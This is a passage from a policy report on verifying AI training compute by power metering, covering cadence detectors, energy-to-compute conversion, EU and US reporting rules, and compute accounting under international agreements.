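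Customers' jobs also start and stop. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) argues that a site's power draw depends on job scheduling as well as on the rhythm within each job, and criticises models that fix the number of jobs. Kimpson and colleagues' simulation runs the same eight background jobs all day. At a busy shared site, lines would appear and disappear as jobs started and stopped.

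A correct alarm does not identify the tenant, and the detector returns a single path even if several runs are under way. The verifier would still need meters further down the power supply, or a placement log it trusted, to find out whose run it had detected.

The alarm is also a poor indicator of the run's size. A 100-megawatt run whose power drops by 30% produces the same 30-megawatt swing as a 37.5-megawatt job whose power drops by 80%. V depends on how far the line stands out from the other fluctuations in the record, so it does not measure even the size of the swing.

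Under an agreement that permits training below a threshold, a site could trigger the detector without breaking any rule. Kimpson and colleagues set its alarm level with small jobs making up 10% of the load, and a site could have more permitted training than that. They acknowledge that the verifier would need to know total energy use to judge a run's size, and that energy use sets only a weak limit on computation if the operator is trying to deceive the verifier.

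### Periodic loads that are not training

Anything that makes the site's power rise and fall about once a second can trigger the detector. To find out how serious this problem is, Kimpson and colleagues tested the three classifiers on seven simulated loads, five of which involved no model training. The last column gives the range across the three classifiers.

| Load | Trains a model? | Records classified as training |
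|---|---|---|
| Full training steps whose results the program discards | No | 100% |
| The calculations of a training step without the model update | No | 97–100% |
| A repeating program unrelated to AI | No | 100% |
| A power controller that switches on and off regularly | No | 100% |
| Inference with requests in regular waves | No | 100% |
| A training run at half the meter's load | Yes | 100% |
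| Training in which GPUs do not wait for each other | Yes | 47–100% |

The classifiers had already separated ordinary training from ordinary inference perfectly, so better software would not solve the problem. If two programs produce the same power record, any detector that uses only that record will classify them the same way. Faster readings can reveal more detail in some cases, but the program in the first row does everything training does until it discards the result.

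False alarms are more likely to come from ordinary work with a regular rhythm than from deliberate imitation of training, which would make no sense for an operator that wants to avoid attention. Kimpson and colleagues give the example of servers that only process prompts and are under constant demand. Another example is a large batch of inference, such as an evaluation of a finished model, which can repeat synchronised calculations and data transfers much as training does. Kimpson and colleagues do not estimate how common such workloads are.

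The hardware can also produce spectral lines of its own. On a single A100, the power controller caused fluctuations at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz whenever the load varied. This should matter less in a cluster, because each GPU's controller acts independently. With 10,000 GPUs, the combined controller fluctuation would be about 100 times that of one GPU, while a synchronised training swing would be 10,000 times one GPU's swing.

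Gravitational-wave researchers keep lists of the spectral lines that their own instruments produce and discard any signal that matches one. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that a verifier could do the same for each facility. The verifier would need access to the facility's hardware to compile the list, and an operator that knew the list could hide training at the listed frequencies. A list would also not help with customers' periodic programs, which can change from day to day.

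### Energy storage between the chips and the meter

Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate batteries or capacitors large enough to flatten the load completely, and they acknowledge that such storage would erase the signal. The storage would not slow training, but the operator would have to buy and maintain it and would lose some energy each time it charged and discharged.

Storage that only reduces the swings is less of a problem. The detector compares a line with the other fluctuations in the same record, so shrinking everything by the same proportion preserves the contrast until the fluctuations are as small as the meter's own noise. At the noise level Kimpson and colleagues assumed, the swings could shrink roughly thirtyfold before that happened. At a shared site, however, storage might cover only the servers that run the training. Other tenants' fluctuations would then stay at full size,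 making the line harder to find.

Operators may install this equipment simply to satisfy their utility. Chatterjee and colleagues list limits that North American utilities and grid operators have proposed. American Transmission Company would cap oscillations faster than 0.1 Hz at 25 megawatts from peak to trough. The Texas grid operator would not allow power to change repeatedly by more than 10 megawatts within five seconds. A 100-megawatt training run with Ko and Zhu's 30% drop would fall by 30 megawatts, exceeding both limits.

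Kimpson and colleagues reply that the verifier can move the meter to the chips' side of the storage. A meter on the storage equipment would also work, because the equipment has to charge and discharge at the training cadence to cancel it out. Both are practical when one large installation serves a whole building or a row of racks.

They are harder to apply when the storage is inside the racks, as in NVIDIA's GB300 systems or the *EasyRider* design, which turns an abrupt 80% drop into a gradual change over tens of seconds. The verifier then needs a meter in each rack. For 20,000 GPUs in racks of 72, that is about 280 meters, far fewer than one per GPU but many more than the one or two on the site's feed.

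Filler work flattens the GPUs' own power draw, and *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* reports that it completely removed the training pulses in one large cluster. Kimpson and colleagues simulated training runs with filler raising the power during the pauses, and their detector caught every one, but nobody has reported running it on power records from a cluster that uses filler.

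## Estimating training compute from a site's electricity use

Whether a legal threshold applies to a training run depends on how many operations the run used. Detecting the run on a power feed does not give that number, but a verifier can estimate it from the site's total electricity use. Even if the verifier knows the chips and the number format, and the whole site is training one model, the true number could be a third lower or almost half higher than the estimate.

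### From operations to gigawatt-hours

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's research service, give the standard hardware formula:

training compute = number of GPUs × peak speed × training time × utilisation.

The number of GPUs multiplied by the training time gives GPU-hours, and multiplying those by the site's power per GPU gives the energy:

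site energy = training compute / (peak speed × utilisation) × site power per GPU.

An H100's peak speed in 16-bit formats is 989 trillion operations per second. At 40% utilisation it does about 396 trillion, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes 70.2 million GPU-hours. If the whole site draws 1.4 kilowatts for each GPU, the run uses 98.3 gigawatt-hours. Finishing it in 90 days takes about 32,500 GPUs, and the site draws about 45 megawatts. A run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations needs a tenth of that power, about 4.5 megawatts, over the same period.

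The 1.4 kilowatts per GPU can be estimated from measurements. The eight-GPU server that Latif and colleagues metered drew 0.99 kilowatts per GPU while training a language model. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds 14% for computing equipment outside the AI servers. Multiplying the result by PUE accounts for cooling and power conversion. *Methodology* cites an average PUE of 1.09 for Google's data centres in 2025 and 1.44 for large data centres in an Uptime Institute survey, which give totals of 1.23 and 1.63 kilowatts per GPU.

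A verifier who started from the server's rated power instead would find too few GPU-hours and underestimate the computation by 22%.

### From gigawatt-hours back to operations

The verifier has to work backwards from energy to compute without knowing the utilisation or the site's exact power per GPU. The table shows how many operations 98.3 GWh could have powered under different assumptions.

| Assumptions | Operations |
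|---|---|
| H100s at 40% utilisation, 1.4 kW per GPU | 1.00 × 10²⁶ |
| H100s at 30% utilisation, 1.6 kW per GPU | 0.66 × 10²⁶ |
| H100s at 50% utilisation, 1.2 kW per GPU | 1.46 × 10²⁶ |
| H100s at 20% utilisation, 1.6 kW per GPU | 0.44 × 10²⁶ |
| H100s at 60% utilisation, 1.2 kW per GPU | 1.75 × 10²⁶ |
| H100s at 40% of their 8-bit peak, 1.4 kW per GPU | 2.00 × 10²⁶ |
| A100s at 40% utilisation, 1.0 kW per GPU | 0.44 × 10²⁶ |

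If utilisation is between 30% and 50% and power is between 1.2 and 1.6 kilowatts, the highest estimate is 2.2 times the lowest. For a threshold of 10²⁶, a run that used less than about 67 GWh would be below the threshold, and one that used more than 150 GWh would be above it. A run that used an amount in between could be on either side.

Those limits are a little pessimistic for an honest run, because they combine low utilisation with high power and high utilisation with low power, whereas busier GPUs normally draw more. But cooling overhead depends little on utilisation, so it can raise or lower the power per GPU in either case. Using the 20% to 60% utilisation range that Erben and colleagues give for language-model training widens the gap between the limits to a factor of four. All of these figures exclude the deliberate changes in energy per operation discussed earlier.

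The formula needs GPU utilisation measured as a share of peak arithmetic speed. Latif and colleagues report an average utilisation of 93% for their language model, but that is the share of time in which the GPU was running any program. The share of peak speed is usually less than half as high, so a verifier who took 93% from an operator's dashboard would overestimate the computation more than twofold.

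The number format can matter as much as utilisation, because an H100's peak speed doubles when it switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. Erben and colleagues called 16-bit training the industry standard in 2025, at least among developers who publish their methods, whereas Epoch AI believes that most frontier runs use 8-bit formats. When a GPU uses more than one format, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the smallest. This tends to overestimate the computation, which a regulator may prefer to missing a large model. They also note that utilisation cannot be measured separately for each program running on a GPU, so the formula has no reliable utilisation figure for a single tenant on a shared GPU.

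At most sites, some of the energy goes to inference. A verifier might try to subtract it by multiplying the number of user queries by the energy per query. Maksimov's *Information Is Power* lists published estimates from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours per query, for different models and under different assumptions. At those rates, a service that answers a billion queries a day would use between 22 and 270 GWh on inference over 90 days. The difference between those figures is more than twice the energy of the whole training run.

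Finally, the law may not count all the computing a developer does to produce a model. Erben and colleagues would count only the run that produced the final model, not abandoned experiments. They would also exclude the generation of synthetic training data, because other models can reuse the data, but they acknowledge that recital 111 of the AI Act suggests it should count. A site meter records the energy for all of this work as one total.

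### Testing the conversion on published models

To test the conversion, one needs a model whose developer has published its GPU-hours and enough detail to calculate the computation in another way. For language models, the other way is

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

The active parameters are those the model uses for each token, which in some designs are only a small part of the total. Each takes about two operations per token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare this formula's result, 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, with a more detailed calculation that gives 4.06 × 10²⁵. The difference is about 6%, so the simple formula is accurate enough for this purpose.

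The GPU-hours and token counts below come from Meta's model cards and DeepSeek's technical report. DeepSeek used the H800, a version of the H100 made for China with slower links between chips but the same peak speed in these formats.

| Model | GPU-hours | Compute from parameters and tokens | Estimate from GPU-hours at 40% | Utilisation that would match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 30.84 million | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 35% |
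| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2.66 million | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 35% |
| Llama 4 Scout (2025) | 5.0 million | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 7.1 × 10²⁴ | 23% |

The estimates are about 15% too high for the first two models and 75% too high for Llama 4 Scout. Even assuming 30% utilisation would have given 5.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Scout, which is still too high, so a verifier who assumed utilisation was between 30% and 50% would have ruled out the true figure.

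Much of the arithmetic in DeepSeek-V3's training used 8-bit formats, but the 35% utilisation in the table is relative to the 16-bit peak. Relative to the 8-bit peak, utilisation was about 17%. A verifier who knew about the 8-bit formats and so assumed 40% of the 8-bit peak would have overestimated the computation by a factor of 2.3. Knowing the format helps only if the verifier also knows what utilisation developers achieve with it.

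This tests only half the method, because it starts from GPU-hours that the developers reported. Neither company has published a site's meter readings for these runs, so the step from gigawatt-hours to GPU-hours remains untested here.

### How Epoch AI estimates a site's power from outside

An outsider without access to a meter can estimate how much power a site is built to use. Epoch AI does this for its public database of AI data centres. It finds sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images, then looks at their cooling equipment. Almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, which the cooling equipment must be large enough to remove.

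Epoch AI counts the cooling units in the images, and the number and diameter of the fans on each. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products converts these into cooling capacity. The power available to computing equipment, or IT power, is then

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead.

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI estimates a facility's total power by multiplying its IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence about the site.

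One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. Epoch AI's model of cooling towers estimates their capacity at 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matches the water flow stated in a permit. When Epoch AI applied the model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The equipment turned out to be air-cooled condensers, not cooling towers. The model does not cover the standard Amazon data centre, which can hold tens of thousands of AI chips, because it has no obvious cooling fans outside.

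According to the product specifications, true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction. The predictions fell between 77% and 118% of the reference values that Epoch AI could find, but Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same data, so this is weaker evidence of accuracy than an independent test would be. More broadly, Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

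Other documents can narrow the range. Air-quality permits list a site's backup generators, and their combined output often matches the site's peak demand. This match is less reliable at the largest AI sites. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

When the type and number of chips are public, Epoch AI calculates IT power from them instead and considers the result more trustworthy. More often, it has to infer the chips from the power, using data on which companies bought which chips and assuming that chips enter service three months after sale. An estimate of a site's computing capacity can therefore be wrong because of errors in the power figure or in the guess about the hardware.

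Epoch AI's database currently covers 96 sites, with 15.1 gigawatts of IT power and 19.6 gigawatts of total facility power. Epoch AI estimates that these sites have 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Small sites are the most likely to be missing. The next table shows four of the largest sites and the site described in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*. Computing capacity is in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak 8-bit speed. The last two columns are calculated from Epoch AI's figures, assuming 40% utilisation and that every chip has the same ratio of 16-bit to 8-bit speed as the H100.

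| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | IT power per H100-equivalent | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1.27 kW | 3.6 days |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 0.85 kW | 2.6 days |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 0.81 kW | 2.9 days |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 MW | 769,000 | 0.83 kW | 3.8 days |
| Google Omaha | 237 MW | 199,000 | 1.19 kW | 15 days |

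New Carlisle has the most power but about a quarter less computing capacity than Colossus 2, because the sites use different chips. Computing capacity per watt is also rising over time. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for a single site's IT power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. These rates imply that capacity per watt at the record-setting sites doubles about every two years. A conversion based on H100s will therefore increasingly underestimate the computing capacity of new sites.

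### Why capacity is a ceiling on training compute

A site's capacity limits how much it can compute in a given time, but any site in the table could pass the 10²⁶ threshold within about two weeks. Colossus 2 could pass the EU's 10²⁵ threshold in a little over six hours. These sites' capacity is therefore no evidence of whether a particular model crossed either threshold, even if Epoch AI's estimate is off by a factor of 1.4.

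The ceiling is more informative for small sites. At 50% utilisation and 1.2 kilowatts per GPU, a run of 10²⁵ operations on H100s needs 3.1 megawatts for 90 days. A site with two megawatts would need 140 days. To rule out a run, the verifier therefore has to assume a maximum length for it. Erben and colleagues say frontier training usually lasts two to four months and is unlikely to take more than a year. A site with less than about 0.8 megawatts could not reach 10²⁵ operations within a year, but a developer could combine several such sites.

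A site normally uses less power than its capacity. Epoch AI estimates average consumption at 60% to 80% of capacity, because some equipment is idle or under maintenance. Part of the gap also arises because sites are designed for the rated power of their equipment, which is more than it actually draws. The racks in which Latif and colleagues made their measurements have a 70-kilowatt supply and hold five eight-GPU servers, which would use just under 40 kilowatts at the measured training draw. Dividing the supply by the measured draw per server would give an estimate of nearly nine servers instead of five.

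A site's grid connection does not always cap its electricity use, because some sites generate part of their own power. *We Can't Manage What We Can't Measure*, by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that xAI ran 20 unpermitted gas turbines at its first Colossus site before the full grid connection was ready, and that the public learned of this only from flyovers commissioned by civil-society groups. A meter on the utility's cable would not have recorded that electricity, so a verifier who wants a site's total has to meter its generators too.

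Knowing a site's capacity is also not enough to tell who is training there. Epoch AI notes that AI companies rent computing from cloud providers under agreements that are often secret, so it may not know which companies use a site or how much of it each one uses.

### What EU law requires developers and data centres to report

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, which brings additional duties such as risk assessment and incident reporting. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will be met. *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by the law firm WilmerHale, summarises the Commission's guidance. Under this guidance, a lower threshold of 10²³ operations helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose,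 and developers may estimate their compute from GPU use or the model's architecture.

A declared estimate of training compute has to be accurate to within 30%, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Energy measurements alone are not precise enough to check this. In the earlier example, the true figure could be 34% below the energy-based estimate or 46% above it, even with the chip and the number format known.

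Developers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation, which authorities can request. Annex XI of the Act requires it to include the computational resources used for training, the training time, and the model's "known or estimated energy consumption". Erben and colleagues propose using the energy figure to check the declared compute. The regulator would infer GPU-hours from the energy, convert them into operations, and compare the result with the declared figure.

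However, the Act lets a developer that does not know its model's energy consumption estimate it from the computational resources used, as Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, confirms in *Energy and resource efficiency*. An energy figure derived from the compute figure cannot be used to check it.

Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10²⁵ operations but declares 9 × 10²⁴, just below the threshold. If the developer calculates its energy use from the false declaration, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per GPU and 40% utilisation, it reports 8.8 GWh. The regulator converts this back with the same assumptions, gets 9 × 10²⁴ and finds that the two figures match. A meter would have recorded 19.7 GWh, which corresponds to between 1.3 and 2.9 × 10²⁵ operations. The declared figure is below that range, so the regulator could tell from the metered energy that it was false, but could not determine the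 true number.

The regulator therefore needs to find out whether a reported energy figure came from a meter. Erben and colleagues think the regulator could use its power under Article 91 to request the information needed for such comparisons. They acknowledge that a developer could pass the check by falsifying its records consistently, because it supplies all the figures. They suggest treating estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten as implausible, and honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. That tolerance would let a developer declare 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP without raising suspicion.

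*AI, Climate, and Transparency* (2024) notes that providers of high-risk systems, a separate category in the Act, must document their computational resources but have no explicit duty to disclose energy use, so there may be no energy figure to compare.

The EU also collects records from data centres under the Energy Efficiency Directive, which requires those with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report every year. *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) lists total energy, water and renewable energy among the reported figures. These reports do not depend on what a model developer declares, which makes them more useful as a check. But each report covers all of a site's tenants for a year, whereas the AI Act's documentation covers one model at every site where it was trained. To compare them, a regulator would need a record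 of how much of each site's energy went to that model. The directive also applies only within the EU, and according to Erben and colleagues, about 75% of data centres are outside Europe.

The Commission may yet ask for better energy figures. Its consultation on measuring AI's energy use ran until 15 May 2026, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). The study behind it covers training and inference and may lead to an energy label. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the Commission sees a need for data on computational resources, electricity consumption and hardware. If developers had to report all three separately and say which figures they had measured, most of the inputs for this section's conversion would be available.

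### US rules and proposals

The US rules on training compute and the proposals on energy reporting have developed separately. The revoked executive order required companies to report large training runs and computing clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but does not require them to report the electricity they used.

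ARI finds no standardised federal or state requirement for data centres to report how they use energy. Utilities know a site's total load but not how it divides between computing and cooling. Operators also disclose little voluntarily. Maksimov, a policy analyst at ARI, cites a 2024 review of 13 major AI data-centre operators, which found that only Google published the electricity use of its AI hardware and only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centres' electricity use separately from the rest of the company's.

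The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, has begun a voluntary pilot survey of 196 data-centre operators in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, D.C. The survey covers energy sources, electricity consumption, servers and cooling. The agency's head has told senators that he plans a second survey and eventually a mandatory national one. Maksimov points out that no law, rule or budget yet commits the agency to this plan.

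In June 2026, Maksimov called on Congress to require such a survey and to have AI data centres report training and inference separately. She argued that power grid planners need to prepare for the different load patterns of training and inference. ARI's earlier proposal had asked for a breakdown by equipment but not by type of work.

If a site reported separate energy figures for training and inference, a verifier would no longer have to guess how much energy went to inference, which is one of the largest uncertainties in estimating training compute. The training figure would still combine every training run at the site, and the operator would have to decide what counted as training. In a shared cloud, the operator might have to classify its tenants' work itself or ask them, and a developer who wanted to hide a training run could describe it as inference.

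A separate proposal would produce faster power records. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, issued its highest level of alert about data centres in May 2026, but its standards do not apply to them because they are customers of the grid rather than part of it. Maksimov wants NERC and the federal energy regulator to extend the standards to data centres. Owners would then have to supply real-time consumption data, and more recorders would operate at the sites. Investigators now often have to reconstruct a disturbance from instruments elsewhere on the grid. Recorders at the sites could also capture the training cadence, if they sampled fast enough and a verifier had access to the data.

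Access is likely to be a problem with the EIA survey too. Maksimov suggests that the agency anonymise and combine the figures before publishing them, to persuade operators to disclose commercially sensitive details. Grid planners could still use the totals, but a regulator checking one developer's declaration would need the individual site's figures, and the proposal does not include a way for the regulator to get them.

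## Where power metering fits in proposals to verify AI agreements

The EU and the US collect electricity reports that rely on operators to tell the truth. An agreement between rival governments could not rely on operators' honesty, because each side would suspect the other of training in secret. Four proposals from 2023 to 2026 describe how the two sides could check each other. The proposals mainly track chips, and when they use power readings, they do so mostly to check what an operator has declared about its chips.

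### What each proposal asks of a power meter

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal relies on logs made by the chips themselves. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, firmware on each AI chip would regularly save a snapshot of the model's weights, compute a digital fingerprint of it, and store the fingerprint or send it to a server the verifier trusts. Inspectors would check whether the logs from a sample of chips match the training the developer declared. The logs make a power meter unnecessary if the operator cannot tamper with the firmware.

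*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, assumes the cheater is a well-funded government. It proposes two uses for power readings. The first is to confirm that a data centre is switched off, which Scher and Thiergart think a verifier could do within a year. The second is to check that a data centre is still running an approved workload. An inspector would read the workload's code while measuring its power draw, then later check only that the draw still matched. Without this baseline, Scher and Thiergart expect power readings to be easy to fool, for example by running training 20% slower so that it resembles inference. They put more weight on rerunning declared work and on limiting network links between groups of chips.

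Mauricio Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, go further in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle check an agreement on its own:

- security features inside the chips
- taps on the network cables between chips
- sensors outside the chips, such as power meters
- whistleblower programmes
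- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Power meters are central only to the sensor layer, which still needs re-execution to confirm that the declared work is real.

Baker and colleagues also explain why they count chips instead of electricity. Electricity use leaves a large physical trace too, but electricity has many more uses than chips, so tracking it would intrude on many more people. It is also hard to trace a power station's output to everyone who uses it, and an operator could spread its chips over many buildings so that no building's power use stood out.

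*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, by the computer scientist Samar Ansari, rates 20 mechanisms by how ready they are to deploy. Power monitoring gets the top rating, "currently deployable", for coarse detection. For identifying AI work specifically, it gets the next rating down, and only when combined with other signals. Ansari compares power monitoring under a treaty to the environmental samples that nuclear inspectors take. The treaty would rely mainly on other mechanisms, including inspections, proof of how a model was trained, and operation counters built into the chips.

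### Compute accounting, step by step

The proposals by Scher and Thiergart and by Baker and colleagues both build on compute accounting, in which the operator shows that its chips ran permitted work for so many hours that too few remain for a forbidden training run.

Suppose an agreement forbids using more than 10²⁵ operations to train any model. A cloud site has 1,000 servers with eight H100s each, and the operator declares the following for a 90-day period. The power figures for training come from the Brookhaven server, and those for inference assume an average of 6 kilowatts per server.

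| Servers | Declared use | GPU-hours | Expected draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Training one model | 5.18 million | 2.38 MW |
| 500 | Inference for customers | 8.64 million | 3.00 MW |
| 200 | Switched off | 3.46 million | 0 MW |
| 1,000 | Total | 17.28 million | 5.38 MW |

The verifier first needs a reliable list of the chips. Inspectors count them, record their identifiers and install cameras so that no chip enters or leaves unnoticed. The list sets the total at 17.28 million GPU-hours.

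Next, the operator accounts for those hours in a registry. A training entry contains everything needed to repeat the run, including the code, data, settings and regular checkpoints. For inference, the operator has to keep users' requests and the model's answers.

The verifier then picks parts of the declared work at random. If 5% of the entries were false, 60 random picks would have a 95% chance of including at least one false entry. Random picks are much less likely to catch an operator that has joined pieces of different runs, because only the joins are false. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running tests that take little compute on every segment, such as checking that the model's weights never change abruptly.

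Trusted hardware repeats the selected parts and compares the results. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this step will be ready in one to five years. Even when the original work was reported honestly, the results can differ slightly because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Baker and colleagues suggest using whole-number arithmetic for inference to avoid most of these differences.

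Finally, the verifier converts the confirmed work into hours and looks for a remainder:

GPU-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation).

At 40% utilisation, the training run in the example performs 7.4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the limit. The verifier has to assume that the operator is efficient, because otherwise an operator could claim low utilisation and use the spare time for something else. If the verifier assumes 50%, the run accounts for only 4.15 million of its 5.18 million hours. The other million or so hours, enough for about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, are unexplained even though the operator was honest. At a site ten times as large, the same proportional discrepancy would allow a run well above the limit.

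Inference is harder to account for because its utilisation varies much more. If the service ran at 10% utilisation and the verifier assumed 20%, half of its hours would be unexplained. Those 4.3 million hours would provide 7.7 × 10²⁴ operations if used for training at 50% utilisation. Adding these to the declared run would bring one model's total to about 1.5 × 10²⁵.

An operator could also pad its declaration by listing the same work twice or claiming calculations it never did. Training provides a particular opportunity for this because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run that needs 10²⁵ operations but in which the chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵. An operator that declared the repetition but skipped it could use the difference for other work.

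### Three ways to use sensors in the accounts

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to bring physical measurements into this calculation. The simplest uses a meter on each server only to count the hours when its chips are active. Those hours go into the formula above, so the result depends on the assumed utilisation and hardly at all on the energy per operation.

A verifier could also estimate the number of operations from energy use, but the same energy can power different amounts of training or inference. Suppose one server's record fits either 100 units of training or 200 of inference, and another's fits either 200 of training or 100 of inference. The operator could run 200 units of inference on the first server and 200 of training on the second, then declare 100 of training on the first and 100 of inference on the second. Both declarations would fit the meter readings, and half the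 work would stay hidden. Baker and colleagues would reject such a pair of declarations because the operator could have done more of both kinds of work by swapping the servers' tasks. This check would rule out one kind of false declaration, but the verifier would still not know the energy per operation.

The third way is to compare the pattern of power use over time with the pattern the declared work should produce, which the verifier can obtain by running that work on similar hardware. An operator might still be able to squeeze the declared work into fewer hours while imitating its usual pattern, an attack that Baker and colleagues say needs study. Customers in a shared cloud also change their programs often, and Scher and Thiergart's baseline would require checking the code again after every major change.

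Limits on network links avoid some of these problems. The operator could divide the 500 inference servers into groups of 16 servers, with 128 GPUs per group, and allow only slow connections between groups. Text requests and answers need little bandwidth, whereas ordinary large-scale training moves far more data. The verifier could then largely rule out a big training run on those servers without estimating how efficiently they work. But the limits could obstruct legitimate image and video services, and new training methods need less communication. Ansari cites INTELLECT-1, a training run whose sites synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

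### Where a power record exposes a false declaration

At the example site, a power record is most useful for checking the 200 servers that are supposed to be off. If they were secretly extending the declared training run, they would add 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations, bringing the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵, and draw about 1.6 megawatts. Even idle, they would draw nearly 0.4 megawatts. A slower clock or easier data would reduce the draw, but the servers would still need electricity to compute, so the verifier could see that the declaration was false without knowing the energy per operation.

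A meter on the site's main feed would be less conclusive. If the inference servers became busy enough to draw as much power as training servers, they would add almost a megawatt, which could account for more than half of the increase. Meters on each row or rack would show which servers drew the extra power. But a reading of zero does not show that the chips are still there, because the operator could have moved them to another building. The verifier needs cameras or an inspection to rule that out.

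An undeclared cluster in the same building would appear as a gap between the readings of two sets of meters. At a PUE of 1.2, the declared servers should bring the site's total to 6.5 megawatts. Another 450 undeclared servers, enough to train a model with 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, would raise the total to about 10.7 megawatts. If the verifier attributed all of that power to the declared servers and their cooling, the PUE would appear to be 2.0, which is implausibly high for a modern AI site.

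An operator could hide a smaller cluster if the verifier was unsure how much power cooling used. If the true PUE was 1.1 and the verifier accepted anything up to 1.3, the operator could run about 120 undeclared servers, which could perform roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations over the 90 days. A cluster of any size with its own generator would not show up on the utility's meter, but it would still give off heat. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest comparing meter readings with the cooling equipment and heat emissions.

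A cluster elsewhere would not affect the site's meters. Ansari notes that infrared images can reveal undeclared data centres by their heat. Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on tracking chips from the factory, because small hidden sites can work together on one model and only a few companies make advanced chips.

If the operator used all 500 servers in the declared inference service for training instead, it could perform 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The list of chips would still be correct, every hour would have an entry, and the operator could explain the higher power draw as a busy period. The rhythm of training in the power readings might reveal the run. Some inference has a similar rhythm, so this would not prove a violation, but the verifier could use it to decide which servers' records to examine first.

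Baker and colleagues describe how a verifier could respond to an ambiguous finding like this. It could ask for an explanation, then repeat a larger sample of the work on the suspect servers. If doubts remained, it could demand more access to the operator's code or a temporary shutdown, which a power meter could confirm. But in a shared building, cutting the power would also interrupt service to customers uninvolved in the dispute. Scher and Thiergart therefore advise against housing AI chips with other important computing.

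### Whether power monitoring is ready now

Ansari's top rating and the A100 measurements mostly concern different tasks, although they seem to conflict. Kimpson and colleagues conclude that power alone constrains hidden computation "only weakly", but that conclusion concerns how many operations a hostile operator could hide on a machine the verifier already knows about. Coarse detection only requires determining whether a large load is present. A meter can reveal whether the 200 servers that should be off are running, even if it can't show how much the other 800 computed.

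They overlap on one task. Ansari also reports that a verifier can convert energy use into an approximate number of operations. This conversion is rough even for an honest site, and a dishonest operator can make it much less accurate. For judging this conversion, the A100 measurements are better evidence than the rating.

The rating describes the equipment more than the strength of the evidence it produces. Ansari counts a mechanism as deployable when working prototypes or products exist, and electricity meters already exist. Ansari also acknowledges that the ratings come from one person's reading of published work rather than from tests or a panel of experts.

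Ansari's example shows that a training run is harder to detect when the meter also measures other loads. Training BLOOM, an open language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, or about 2% of the example site's total. That load would be obvious on a cable supplying only the training hardware but easy to miss on the site's main feed.

Ansari also notes that no published study had measured how often power-based detection mistakes other work for training, and says regulators need such error rates before they rely on the method. The cadence detector's false-alarm rate comes from simulations, so it only partly meets that need.

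Baker and colleagues are more cautious than Ansari about what the sensors can do. They say the sensor layer still has unsolved technical problems and suits agreements that can tolerate a small share of unexplained computing. The A100 results mainly weaken their method of estimating operations from energy. Counting active hours and comparing power patterns both remain possible, but the first depends on an assumed utilisation and the second is vulnerable to imitation. Kimpson and colleagues themselves recommend combining power with other measurements. The next steps they name are metering the power feed and extending the work from one device to a whole facility.

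### When the cloud provider checks its tenants

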